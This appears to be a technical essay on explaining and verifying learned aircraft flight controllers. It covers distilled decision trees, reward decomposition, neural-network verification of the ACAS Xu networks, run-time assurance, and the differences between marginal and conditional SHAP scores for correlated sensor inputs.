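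Trees of this kind switch because each leaf holds one fixed command. They are also an inefficient way to write down a smooth control law. The controller in the worked example of SHAP was $2q + a$. If both inputs vary over a range of 10 units, a tree that tests one input at a time divides this square into rectangles. For the tree's command to stay within half a unit of the correct one, $2q + a$ can vary by at most 1 inside each rectangle. The largest rectangle that allows this is a quarter of a unit wide in $q$ and half a unit in $a$, so the tree needs 800 leaves to cover the square.

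Researchers have tried several ways around this. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) grows a tree one branch at a time where more detail is useful. The study compared these trees, at sizes from 3 to 31 decision nodes, with full trees, whose branches all have the same depth. With enough nodes, the asymmetric trees came closer to the network's reward than full trees of the same size. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) instead starts with a finished copy and cuts off branches while tracking its performance, so that a reader can see which rules matter.

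Some methods train the readable policy directly, which avoids any loss in copying. SYMPOL, a method in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), adjusts a tree's tests and commands by gradient descent, as in training a neural network. Its trees averaged 50.5 nodes after pruning, out of a possible 255, and earned significantly more reward than trees from other methods on several control tasks. However, the work cautions that trees may not be ideal where the environment follows physical relationships, which is a serious concern for flight control.

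A formula may suit physics better. *Kozax* (2025) describes software that evolves formulas by scoring many candidates on the task and building new ones from the best. It consistently solved the acrobot, a two-link pendulum that must swing itself up. However, the test used only the sign of the formula's output, so the result is again a rule for switching between two extremes. Readable policies can still be smooth. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for short programs that behave like a trained network and used them to drive a simulated racing car. They found that the programs can drive more smoothly than the networks and transfer more easily to environments not seen in training.

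The drawback is clearer on a harder task. Bastani and colleagues copied a network that controls the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, into a decision tree. The tree earned a reward of 4,014, about 4 per cent less than the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes, 4,879 of them leaves. With one rule per leaf and 50 rules to a page, it would fill almost 100 printed pages. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does not count such deep trees as interpretable. Anyone can trace the tests that led to one command, but nobody can work through the whole tree in their head.

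There is no agreed threshold between the two. Rudin mentions the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once. By that limit, a person could follow a path of seven tests but not take in the 128 leaves that a tree of that depth can have. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, point out that claims about interpretability depend on the definition used. They also found that no type of policy gives the best trade-off between readability and performance on every task. This is to be expected, because a rule that is short in one form can be very long in another, as the 800-leaf tree shows.

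### A tree that only explains

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes interpretable policies, which choose the actions themselves, from surrogate models, which approximate an opaque policy so that people can study it. Guo, Zhou and Wei (2022), in *Exploring online and offline explainability in deep reinforcement learning*, built surrogates for two networks that keep aircraft apart in simulated traffic. Every 12 seconds, each network issues a command for each aircraft to speed up, slow down or hold its speed.

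They used soft decision trees. Where an ordinary node tests one input against a threshold, a soft node weighs all the inputs together and returns the probability of taking the left branch:

$$p(s) = \sigma(\beta \, w \cdot s)$$

Here $w$ holds the node's weights, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how steep it is. Each leaf holds a probability for each of the three actions. Because the probabilities change gradually with the weights, gradient descent can train the tree to imitate the network.

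The network still gives the advice, so Rudin's objection applies in full. Guo and colleagues measured how often their trees matched it. For one network, the best trees chose the same action as the network in 95.8 per cent of states in one traffic scenario and 97.7 per cent in the other. For the other network, no tree got above 78.6 per cent in the first scenario. Each aircraft gets a decision every 12 seconds, so a tree that matches 78.6 per cent of decisions gives about one wrong explanation per aircraft per minute.

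Even the high percentages are hard to interpret. In the second scenario, a tree with a single node agreed with the first network 88.9 per cent of the time. Such a tree has only two leaves, so if each leaf gives its most probable action, the tree can recommend at most two of the three actions. A controller could agree with the network that often and still never tell an aircraft to slow down. VIPER's weights address this problem, but a plain agreement score does not.

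The soft trees are not easy to read either. Each node has up to 42 weights, seven for each of six aircraft. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the trees contain too much information for users, and add a plot that highlights only the most heavily weighted input at each node along the path. The surrogate therefore needs a feature attribution of its own, and this one is cruder than SHAP because it ignores the input's value. An input with a large weight contributes little when its value is close to average, which SHAP would take into account.

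### Splitting the reward instead

Reward decomposition makes a different part of the controller readable. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control through Reward Decomposition* (Lemos, 2022, Delft) applies it to a linear model of a Cessna Citation 500's pitching motion. The controller moves the elevator by −0.1, 0 or +0.1 degrees twenty times a second. The reward has three terms, which penalise error in the pitch angle, passenger discomfort when the load factor leaves the range from 0.7 to 1.3 g, and flying below 1,900 metres.

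The controller uses a form of Q-learning, but Lemos trained a separate network for each reward term, and the controller takes the action with the highest total. To explain why it chose action $a_1$ over $a_2$, one subtracts the values term by term:

$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

Here $c$ stands for tracking, comfort or altitude. In one test the aircraft was pitching down towards its target angle, with the load factor already at 0.7 g, and the controller did not move the elevator. More nose-down elevator would have reduced the comfort value by more than it improved the tracking value, and less would have reduced the tracking value by more than it improved the comfort value. In another test, following the target would have taken the aircraft below 1,900 metres. The tracking term still decided the action 18.6 seconds into the flight, but two seconds later the altitude term outweighed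 it and the controller began to raise the nose.

Lemos also introduced a way to summarise a stretch of flight. For each decision, it finds the smallest set of reward terms that justifies the chosen action over an alternative, then counts how often each term appears in these sets.

This method helped explain a fault in which the aircraft sometimes strayed briefly from its target angle. The term-by-term values showed that comfort was driving those decisions at a load factor of about 1 g, far from either limit. The comfort network was overestimating the possible gain. A controller trained without decomposition strayed in a similar way, but its single total did not show why. Over 25 training runs each, the two types performed about equally well, although the decomposed one took almost three times as long to train. Lemos did not test the explanations on pilots.

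Unlike SHAP values, these values are the numbers that the controller compares when it chooses an action, so engineers don't have to select background data or fill in missing inputs to obtain them. However, they don't reveal the control law. An engineer learns that comfort outweighed tracking in a given state, but not how the command would change if the pitch rate rose by one degree per second. The function from measurements to values still consists of three networks with about 34,000 weights each, whereas the pitch network of Heyer and colleagues has 50.

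The method also would not help much with that pitch network. In its current form, it requires a controller that chooses from a list of actions by comparing their values, but the pitch network can output any elevator angle directly. The network's reward also has only one term, so it can't be split.

### Flying the copy

A safety check on a tree copied from a neural network applies only to the tree. Bastani and colleagues tested a 31-node tree that had played 50 perfect games of a simplified version of Pong. An automated check of all possible starts found that the paddle could oscillate and miss a ball that began near the edge of the screen. The original network did not have this fault, but they had no way of knowing whether it had others. If the tree had passed the check, they would have learned just as little about the network.

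The natural reply is to discard the network and use the tree as the controller. The two then don't need to agree, and Rudin's objection no longer applies because the explanation is the controller. A readable controller is also easier to repair. Bastani and colleagues examined the failing case, added one node at the top of the tree to choose a safer action there, then repeated the check and found no more failures.

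This reply is strong, but reading a controller is not enough to establish that it is stable. Cart-pole is a very favourable case, since a tree with one test and two leaves can get a perfect score. But when Bastani and colleagues analysed a perfect-scoring tree and the network it was derived from, neither was stable. The reward required only that the pole stay up, which it can do while wobbling indefinitely. They obtained a stable tree by copying a conventional controller designed from a model of the cart, and they needed a separate mathematical proof to show that the tree was stable. That proof covered only starting states in which all four measurements were within 0.03 of zero.

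The stable tree had one test and two leaves, and each leaf held a linear formula instead of a fixed command. An aircraft engineer would recognise this as a small gain schedule, with one set of gains on each side of a threshold. Linear leaves also avoid hundreds of tiny steps, although the command can still jump where two leaves meet. This is probably the most promising readable form for a pitch controller, and authorities and engineers already know how to examine similar designs.

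A fixed tree would also share gain scheduling's inability to adapt to sudden changes in the aircraft. If damage alters how the aircraft responds to its elevator, the tree will go on applying the old gains. A tree that updates itself could adapt, but it will contain rules that nobody has read.

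## The case for proof and run-time protection in place of explanation

Bastani and colleagues needed a mathematical proof even for a tree with two leaves, because reading the tree did not show that the pole would settle. Researchers in formal verification apply the same reasoning to controllers in general. A controller is safe if it keeps the aircraft out of dangerous states from every starting point it may meet, and explanations of individual commands, however accurate, cannot cover all of those starting points. These researchers therefore want a guarantee over a whole set of states or, failing that, a protective system that works whatever the network does.

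Ordinary testing can also miss faults. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) discusses a collision-avoidance system that engineers had earlier tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters. The paper argues that such testing is not enough for a neural network, because its inputs vary continuously and a fault can lie between the tested points.

### Bounding a network over a region

Suppose one hidden neuron computes $z = 2q - a + 1$ from the pitch rate $q$ and the angle of attack $a$, in arbitrary units, and then applies a ReLU. Let $q$ range from −1 to 1 and $a$ from 0 to 2. Then $z$ is smallest when $q$ is lowest and $a$ is highest, at 2·(−1) − 2 + 1 = −3, and largest in the opposite case, at 2·1 − 0 + 1 = 3. The ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the neuron's output lies between 0 and 3 for all of the infinitely many states in the region. Repeating this calculation layer by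 layer gives bounds on the controller's command. If the upper bound is below a limit, no state in the region can produce a command that exceeds that limit.

Interval bounds are never wrong, but they are often too wide to be useful. Suppose a second neuron has the same weights and the network outputs the first neuron minus the second. The output is always zero, yet the intervals allow anything from −3 to 3, because they let one neuron take its highest value while the other takes its lowest. Better methods keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs by enclosing the ReLU between two straight lines:

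$$0.5z \le \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le 0.5z + 1.5$$

Subtracting one neuron from the other cancels the $0.5z$ terms, so the output must lie between −1.5 and 1.5. Splitting the region at $z = 0$ removes the remaining error, because both neurons output $z$ where $z$ is positive and 0 where it is negative, making their difference zero in each part.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best current tools combine linear bounds with splitting in this way. Splitting takes the most computation, since 300 ReLUs could in principle need $2^{300}$ cases. Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

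An engineer could try to prove that, in the Citation's pitch network, raising the pitch rate never reduces the nose-down command within the flight envelope. SHAP gives the sign of the pitch rate's contribution only in the states explained, while the proof would also cover the rest, including states in which another input masks a reversed response. The network has only four inputs and ten neurons, and leading verification tools can handle its S-shaped activation function. However, the network keeps learning in flight, so a proof would go out of date, as an explanation does.

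### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that either reports "clear of conflict" or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified hardware. They trained 45 networks to imitate the table as a possible replacement. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

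Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. It outputs a score for each of the five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues wrote to check these networks, searches for an input that breaks a stated property. It represents each ReLU by two variables, the values before and after the function is applied, and temporarily allows them to violate the function. It then repairs one inconsistency at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only if repeated repairs fail. Any consistent assignment it finds is a counterexample, and if it exhausts the possibilities without finding one, the property holds. After Reluplex had split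 about 10 per cent of the neurons, the others often needed no splitting.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Holds for 41, timed out on 4 |
| Similar encounters: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Holds for 1, fails for 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Holds for all |
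| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Holds |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Fails |
| Consistent advice in a specific region (three properties) | 1 each | Holds for all |

The failure after "weak left" confirmed a discrepancy with the original table that simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures in the second row arose because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. The engineers decided that this was acceptable, so the property they had written down was not one they needed.

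These checks were slow, with the first property taking almost 110 hours of computing for the 41 networks on which it held. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, each within a limit of 116 seconds. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. The networks have not changed since 2017, so the speedup comes from better algorithms and from hardware that includes graphics processors.

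Each of these properties concerns a single advisory. A network could satisfy all of them and still steer an aircraft into a collision through a series of individually reasonable turns. Katz and colleagues did not verify that following the advisories avoids collisions, and left that to later work.

### Reachability in the closed loop

Reachability analysis addresses sequences of commands by following a whole set of states through time:

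1. Start with a set of states that contains every possible starting condition.
2. Bound the commands that the network can issue anywhere in the set.
3. Put the set and those commands through the aircraft's equations of motion, and enclose every state that could result after one control period.
4. Repeat with the new set until the end of the time window.

If none of the sets contains a dangerous state, no flight from the starting set can reach one within that time. If a set does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because each set also includes some states that the aircraft cannot reach. This excess accumulates because it becomes part of the starting set for the next step.

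Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compared four tools on 12 closed-loop tasks. One task, VerticalCAS, is related to ACAS Xu and uses nine small networks to advise climbs and descents once a second. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder, descending towards it, and must not come within 100 feet of it vertically during the next ten seconds. If the pilot responds to each advisory with the middle of the permitted accelerations, the system is safe at descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and fails at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot chooses the worst permitted acceleration, it also fails at 22.5. The networks are the same in both cases, so the different results at 22.5 are due entirely to the assumption about the pilot.

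The other tasks show how far the tools can go at present:

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, 12 states, 5 seconds | Proved in 33 s | Proved in 58 min | Inconclusive |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | Proved in 412 s | Proved in 135 s | Inconclusive |
| Same robot, network trained on sets of states | Proved in 2 s | Proved in 22 s | Proved in 8 s |
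| Airplane, 12 states, 2 seconds | Violation found | Violation found | Violation found |
| Spacecraft docking, 40 seconds | Inconclusive | No result listed | Inconclusive |

The airplane controller had to keep the sideways position and the three attitude angles within limits, starting from a range of speeds and angles. From the most extreme starting point, it broke the position limit within seven control periods, or 0.7 seconds. The model is very simple, with a mass of 1 and gravity of 1, so the result applies to the method and not to any real aircraft.

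The inconclusive results are more of a concern for flight control. In the docking task, simulations suggest that the controller is safe, but CORA's enclosures grew too large to be useful, and JuliaReach proved safety only after the range of starting velocities was halved. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach needed the starting range of positions and velocities reduced to a hundredth of its width. The cart-pole task has a control period of 0.02 seconds, the same as the Citation simulation. Only CORA proved anything about it, and only after each dimension of the starting set was reduced to 40 per cent, which leaves about 2.6 per cent of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that frequent control steps make the enclosures looser.

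No controller in this competition has more than a thousand neurons, so size alone would not exclude the pitch network. The length of a flight might, because ten seconds at 50 hertz is 500 steps and a climb to cruising altitude takes tens of thousands. One of the robot's two networks was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times as fast as the standard one. This suggests that designers can partly address the problem by planning for verification before training.

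### Lyapunov and barrier certificates

A certificate is a function of the state that changes in a known direction at every step. Checking one step from every state therefore covers any length of time, without the long chain of enclosures.

A Lyapunov function $V$ works like a measure of height in a bowl whose lowest point is the desired state, here written as 0. (It is a different function from the value function of reinforcement learning.) Let $\pi(x)$ be the network's command in state $x$, and $f(x,\pi(x))$ the next state. For every state in a bounded region $V(x) \le c$, the engineer must show that:

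$$V(0)=0, \qquad V(x)>0 \;\text{ and }\; V(f(x,\pi(x)))<V(x) \;\text{ whenever } x\neq 0$$

The value falls at every step, so the aircraft can't leave the region. If the system is continuous, the aircraft must also settle at the desired state.

A barrier certificate guarantees safety without requiring the aircraft to settle. It is a function $B$ that meets three conditions:

- $B(x) \le 0$ in every starting state.
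- $B(x) > 0$ in every unsafe state.
- If $B(x) \le 0$ now, then $B \le 0$ in the next state too.

Consider an aircraft that is $h$ metres above a minimum altitude and descending at $v$ metres per second. Suppose that a pull-up reduces the descent rate by 5 metres per second every second. Stopping the descent then takes $v^2/10$ metres, so a suitable barrier function is the stopping distance minus the height available:

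$$B = \frac{v^2}{10} - h$$

At 50 metres and a descent rate of 20, $B$ is 40 − 50 = −10, and the aircraft can still recover. At the same height and a descent rate of 25, $B$ is 12.5 and it's too late to recover. $B$ stays constant during a full pull-up, so a controller that always pulls up fully when $B$ reaches zero meets the third condition. To certify a learned controller, the engineer has to prove that it pulls up at least this hard in every state where $B$ is zero.

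Finding a suitable function is also difficult for a full aircraft. Researchers now often train a second network to serve as the certificate, then use a verifier to check the conditions. One benchmark in Ladner and colleagues' competition applies this approach to the stability of a network that controls a two-dimensional quadrotor. Two tools settled all 80 cases, proving 68 and refuting 12, while the other tools proved none. Each case covers only a band of states between two levels of $V$. The benchmark also replaces the quadrotor's real equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them.

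Another benchmark, cersyve, checks barrier-type conditions over a whole bounded state space for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools solved all 12 cases, half of which were violations. These results are useful, but verifying a certificate for six variables is considerably easier than verifying one for a business jet with flexible wings, changing fuel mass and a pilot.

### Run-time assurance

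If engineers can't prove enough about the network, they can build a system whose safety doesn't depend on it. Run-time assurance pairs an untrusted controller with a monitor and a trusted backup controller. The monitor continually checks the system's state, and a switching condition determines when the backup takes over. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that the learned component "may still contain surprises" and relies on the architecture to stop them from affecting safety.

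ASTM International, a standards organisation, has published a design framework for such systems. The 2017 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*, covered only unmanned aircraft, but the title of the 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, drops that restriction. The framework is for functions whose developers did not follow traditional aerospace processes, and it offers protection in operation as an alternative to assurance during design. The protective components must still meet whatever level of design assurance the safety assessment demands. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including co-authors from the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing, described the thinking behind the 2021 edition while it was still in preparation.

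The difficult part is deciding when to switch. In the altitude example, an aircraft descending at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to recover, but the monitor has to act earlier because detection and switching take time. Suppose they take half a second, during which the learned controller may increase the descent rate by up to 4 metres per second every second. In the worst case, the aircraft loses 10.5 metres and is then descending at 22 metres per second. The backup needs another 48.4 metres to stop the descent, so the monitor has to act 58.9 metres above the minimum altitude. This calculation requires only a limit on how much any command could worsen the descent in half a second, so it can be done without knowledge of the network.

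It does require knowledge of the aircraft. If ice on the wings reduces the backup's pull-up from 5 to 4 metres per second every second, the recovery takes 71 metres in total and the aircraft drops 12 metres below the limit. Designers can guard against this by assuming a pull-up of only 2.5, which raises the switching point to about 107 metres. But the monitor will then interrupt many descents that the learned controller would have levelled off safely. Each unnecessary switch replaces a capable controller with a simpler one and may jolt the aircraft.

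This trade-off is particularly awkward for the kind of controller that Heyer and colleagues propose, whose main advantage is adapting to sudden changes in the aircraft. After damage, the monitor's stopping distances are wrong, so it may take control away from the only controller that has adapted and give it to a backup that may be unable to fly the aircraft. Run-time assurance works better when the learned controller only improves on a conventional one that could finish the flight than when the learned controller is meant to rescue the aircraft.

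### Learned controllers in flight

Engineers have flown a Citation II with a controller that learned and adapted during the flights. Konatala, Milz et al. (2024) report the tests in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*. A companion paper, *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller et al., 2024), calls them the first demonstration of online reinforcement learning in an automatic flight control system for this category of aircraft.

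The control law used in the flights, however, is much easier to interpret than a deep network. *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, an earlier account of the work, describes a law that fits a local linear model of the aircraft in flight and uses reinforcement learning to minimise a quadratic cost. The best command for such a model and cost is a weighted sum of the state variables, so the law is closer to a set of gains that updates itself. An engineer could in principle record those gains at each moment and analyse them with conventional tools. The flights are good evidence that learning in flight is practical, but weaker evidence for using a fixed network with thousands of weights.

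Since 2022, the US Air Force and DARPA, the American defence research agency, have used the X-62A, a modified F-16, to test air-combat agents based on deep networks. Safety pilots on board could disengage the agents, but DARPA reported in 2024 that the pilots had not needed to do so during mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. A pilot who can take over is a form of run-time assurance, acting as both monitor and backup. Safe flights under that arrangement don't establish that the agents would be safe without the pilot, or that an automatic monitor would have noticed trouble as early.

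### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the specified properties, and only for the aircraft as modelled. Proving that the elevator never exceeds its limit, for example, does not show whether it oscillates. A specified property may also turn out not to matter, as with the one that 35 ACAS Xu networks failed.

Small changes to the model of a system can reverse a verification result. In ARCH-COMP, three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum within its limits in time, using a model in which the controller issues a new command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, immrax, used a model in which the command changes continuously and found that the same controller fails. Each result is correct for the model it used. A flight computer works in discrete steps, but it also has delays and sensor noise that both models leave out.

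The verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results, or claims of a violation without a valid counterexample, from eight of the 13 tools. Agate, an early prototype, produced 955 of these. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth in the main ranking, produced 94, and the winning tool produced one. Rounding is part of the problem, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while the network runs on a computer that rounds. Katz and colleagues state that Reluplex's safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee correct answers. The competition's organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that a separate, simpler program could check.

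These objections show that a proof needs the same scrutiny as any other safety evidence, but they do not make it as weak as a SHAP plot. A reviewer can list a proof's assumptions (the region, the equations, the control period and the property) and challenge each one. It is much harder to list what must be true for plausible SHAP values to imply that the next thousand commands are safe.

### Using explanations to choose properties

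Explanation can still help engineers decide what to prove. An engineer who sees an unexpectedly high SHAP value for a sensor can write a property to check, for example that no error of up to 2 degrees in that sensor changes the elevator command by more than half a degree. A verifier then determines whether the property holds across the whole region. SHAP is again a debugging aid here, but the verifier provides a much stronger test. The engineer must still check the properties that the hazard analysis requires, whatever the SHAP values suggest.

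Explanations can also help engineers interpret a counterexample. Those who studied the 35 ACAS Xu failures needed to know why the networks rated "clear of conflict" poorly before they could decide whether it mattered. SHAP values for a single network would not have revealed the cause, which was the previous advisory. That advisory selects the network to run and is not among its five inputs.

Engineers can also verify an explanation directly. One VNN-COMP benchmark combines a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images with another that generates those images from the aircraft's position and heading. Its designers approximated the combined network with a linear formula for each region, and used verification tools to check whether the network's output always stays within a stated margin of the formula. This held in 59 of the 60 cases and failed in one, and nine tools settled all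 60. The approach partly answers Rudin's objection that nobody knows where a separate explanation is wrong. Within each verified region, an engineer can read the formula as an ordinary set of gains and knows that its error cannot exceed the margin. The guarantee depends on how closely the generated images match real camera images, and a formula with a wide margin may be too imprecise to be useful.

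## What SHAP reports when inputs are correlated

SHAP's coalition function creates input states by mixing current and background measurements. These states can be physically impossible when the inputs depend on one another, as flight measurements nearly always do. A verifier also covers states that the aircraft may never reach when it bounds a network's commands over a region, but the engineer chooses that region, whereas SHAP generates its mixed states automatically.

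### Why flight measurements move together

The four inputs of the Citation's pitch network overlap heavily. One is the pitch rate and another is the pitch rate minus its reference, so the two are equal whenever the outer loop commands a pitch rate of zero. In still air with the wings level, the pitch angle equals the angle of attack plus the angle of climb, so pitch angle and angle of attack are equal in level flight. The inputs of other controllers overlap even more. Aircraft carry duplicate sensors in case one fails, and the flying-wing networks of Yue and colleagues also receive time-lagged states. A measurement from a few hundredths of a second ago is nearly identical to the current one.

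Suppose the pitch rate is 1 degree per second and SHAP fills in a pitch-rate error of −9 from another moment. Together, these values imply a reference of 10 degrees per second, which the outer loop may never command. Researchers call such a combination an *off-manifold state* because the states a system does produce form a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible combinations.

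Inputs can depend on one another even when their correlation is zero. If the nose swings steadily up and down, the pitch rate is highest as the pitch angle passes through its middle value and zero at either extreme. Over a full cycle the two are uncorrelated, yet the pairs trace an ellipse, and an angle and rate paired at random will usually fall off it. Correlations alone therefore cannot establish that inputs are safe to mix.

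### Two ways to fill in a missing input

Marginal and conditional SHAP use the same Shapley formula with different coalition functions:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Here $x_S$ is the current values of the known inputs and $X_{\bar S}$ is the left-out inputs. Marginal SHAP takes all the left-out values from the same recorded state, so it preserves the relations among them and breaks only their relation to the known inputs. Conditional SHAP requires the analyst to estimate which left-out values are likely given the known ones. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) describes one method, which weights each recorded state by how closely it matches the known inputs. If two sensors are duplicates and the known one reads 2 degrees,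 nearly all the weight goes to states in which both read about 2.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional function but approximated it by assuming that the inputs are independent. As a result, KernelSHAP estimates marginal values in practice, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. The KernelSHAP studies of the descent vehicle, the flying wing and the runway assistant therefore probably report marginal scores. According to Sarpong and Commey, the coalition function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution, and under their reporting checklist, researchers should state the assumptions behind their scores.

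### Two sensors and two policies

Suppose that an aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors that agree exactly in normal flight. Their readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are measured from the usual angle, so they average zero. The policy is

$$f = x_1 + k(x_1 - x_2)$$

The policy ignores sensor 2 when $k = 0$ and adds ten times the disagreement between the sensors when $k = 10$. The disagreement is always zero in normal flight, so the two policies issue identical commands and nobody can tell them apart using recordings of normal flights. If the sensors also agree perfectly in the training simulator, both policies earn the same reward, so maximizing reward does not determine which one training produces.

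When both sensors read 2, each policy commands 2. The expected commands for each coalition are:

| Known readings | Marginal, k = 0 | Marginal, k = 10 | Conditional, either k |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor 1 | 2 | 22 | 2 |
| Sensor 2 | 0 | −20 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Marginal SHAP averages over the two orders in which the sensors can be added and gives them scores of (2, 0) for $k = 0$ and (22, −20) for $k = 10$. Conditional SHAP gives (1, 1) for both policies.

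The scores of 22 and −20 come from mixtures such as a reading of 2 from sensor 1 and −3 from sensor 2, for which the policy with $k = 10$ commands 52. Such readings never occur together in normal flight, so an engineer asking why the aircraft is pitching now could reasonably call these scores an artefact.

Suppose sensor 2 sticks at 0 while the true angle is 2. The policy with $k = 0$ commands 2, but the policy with $k = 10$ commands 22. Marginal SHAP showed this danger before the fault, because it gave sensor 2 a contribution of −20 under $k = 10$, and removing that contribution takes the command from 2 to 22. It did so by relying on behaviour that never appears in normal flight. Conditional SHAP gave the two policies the same scores, which hid a difference that becomes critical when a sensor fails.

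Scores computed after the failure can be misleading too. Sensor 2 now reads its background average, so marginal SHAP gives it zero and assigns all 22 to sensor 1, which is working correctly. Only a comparison with the scores before the failure shows that the loss of the −20 caused the jump. Conditional SHAP, still using the relations found in normal flight, gives (12, 10) for $k = 10$ and (2, 0) for $k = 0$. It now distinguishes the policies, but only after the failure.

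Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues describe the general pattern in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020). If $n$ inputs reflect only $d$ underlying quantities, normal states satisfy $n - d$ equations, each of which sets some expression to zero. Adding a multiple of any of these expressions to a model changes its output only in off-manifold states. For two sensors measuring one angle, the only equation is $x_1 - x_2 = 0$, so adding $k(x_1 - x_2)$ changes the output only when the sensors disagree. Conditional SHAP cannot detect such a change because it uses the model's outputs only in normal states.

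This makes marginal scores easy to manipulate. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 per cent of the data, but its overall marginal score for sex was zero. The two networks' conditional SHAP scores were similar. Training could accidentally hide a controller's dependence on a sensor in the same way, although an engineer has no obvious motive for hiding it.

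### How an unused input gets credit

Conditional SHAP can give credit to an input that the policy ignores. Let the policy be $f = x_1$, and let both inputs be Gaussian with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation $\rho$. If only $x_2$ is known, the expected value of $x_1$ is $\rho x_2$. Input 2 therefore adds $\rho x_2$ when it arrives first, and nothing when it arrives after $x_1$:

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\rho x_2 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho x_2$$

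With a correlation of 0.95 and $x_2 = 1$, the unused input scores 0.475. If $x_1$ is also 1, it scores only 0.525, even though it alone determines the command.

This does not violate Shapley's null-player condition, which applies to the game, not the policy. In the game, when $x_2$ is revealed first, the expected command rises from 0 to 0.95, so input 2 contributes. Its contribution is information about the command, but the engineer may have wanted to know its influence on the command.

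Conditional SHAP can even assign importance to an input that the model does not use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, conditional SHAP assigned it importance and reduced the relative importance of the other inputs. They consider this useful because it can reveal that a model relies on a sensitive attribute through correlated inputs. With a flight controller, it could confuse engineers who disconnected an unreliable sensor from the policy and still found it near the top of the SHAP plot.

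### The case for each method

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend marginal SHAP by distinguishing a quantity in the world from the number a computer receives for it. Changing one number does not change the others, however closely the underlying quantities are related. To find out how the numbers affect the output, the analyst should therefore fix the known ones and draw the rest independently of them. This distinction fits a controller well, because a stuck sensor changes the number the computer receives without changing the airflow it measures.

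Aas and colleagues instead ask what output to expect when only some inputs are known. The conditional expectation is the best answer in the sense that it minimises squared error. By that standard, KernelSHAP can be very wrong when inputs are dependent, even for a linear model.

The experiments on both sides are partly circular, because each side measures accuracy against its own definition of the correct attribution, which the other side may reject. Janzing and colleagues tested linear functions of three and ten inputs, and linear models of smartphone motion data. Marginal SHAP came closer to the correct attribution, which they defined as gain × (value − mean). But this is also the formula for marginal SHAP on a linear model, so only estimation error could make the two differ. Aas and colleagues similarly measure accuracy against "true" Shapley values that they define with the conditional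 expectation.

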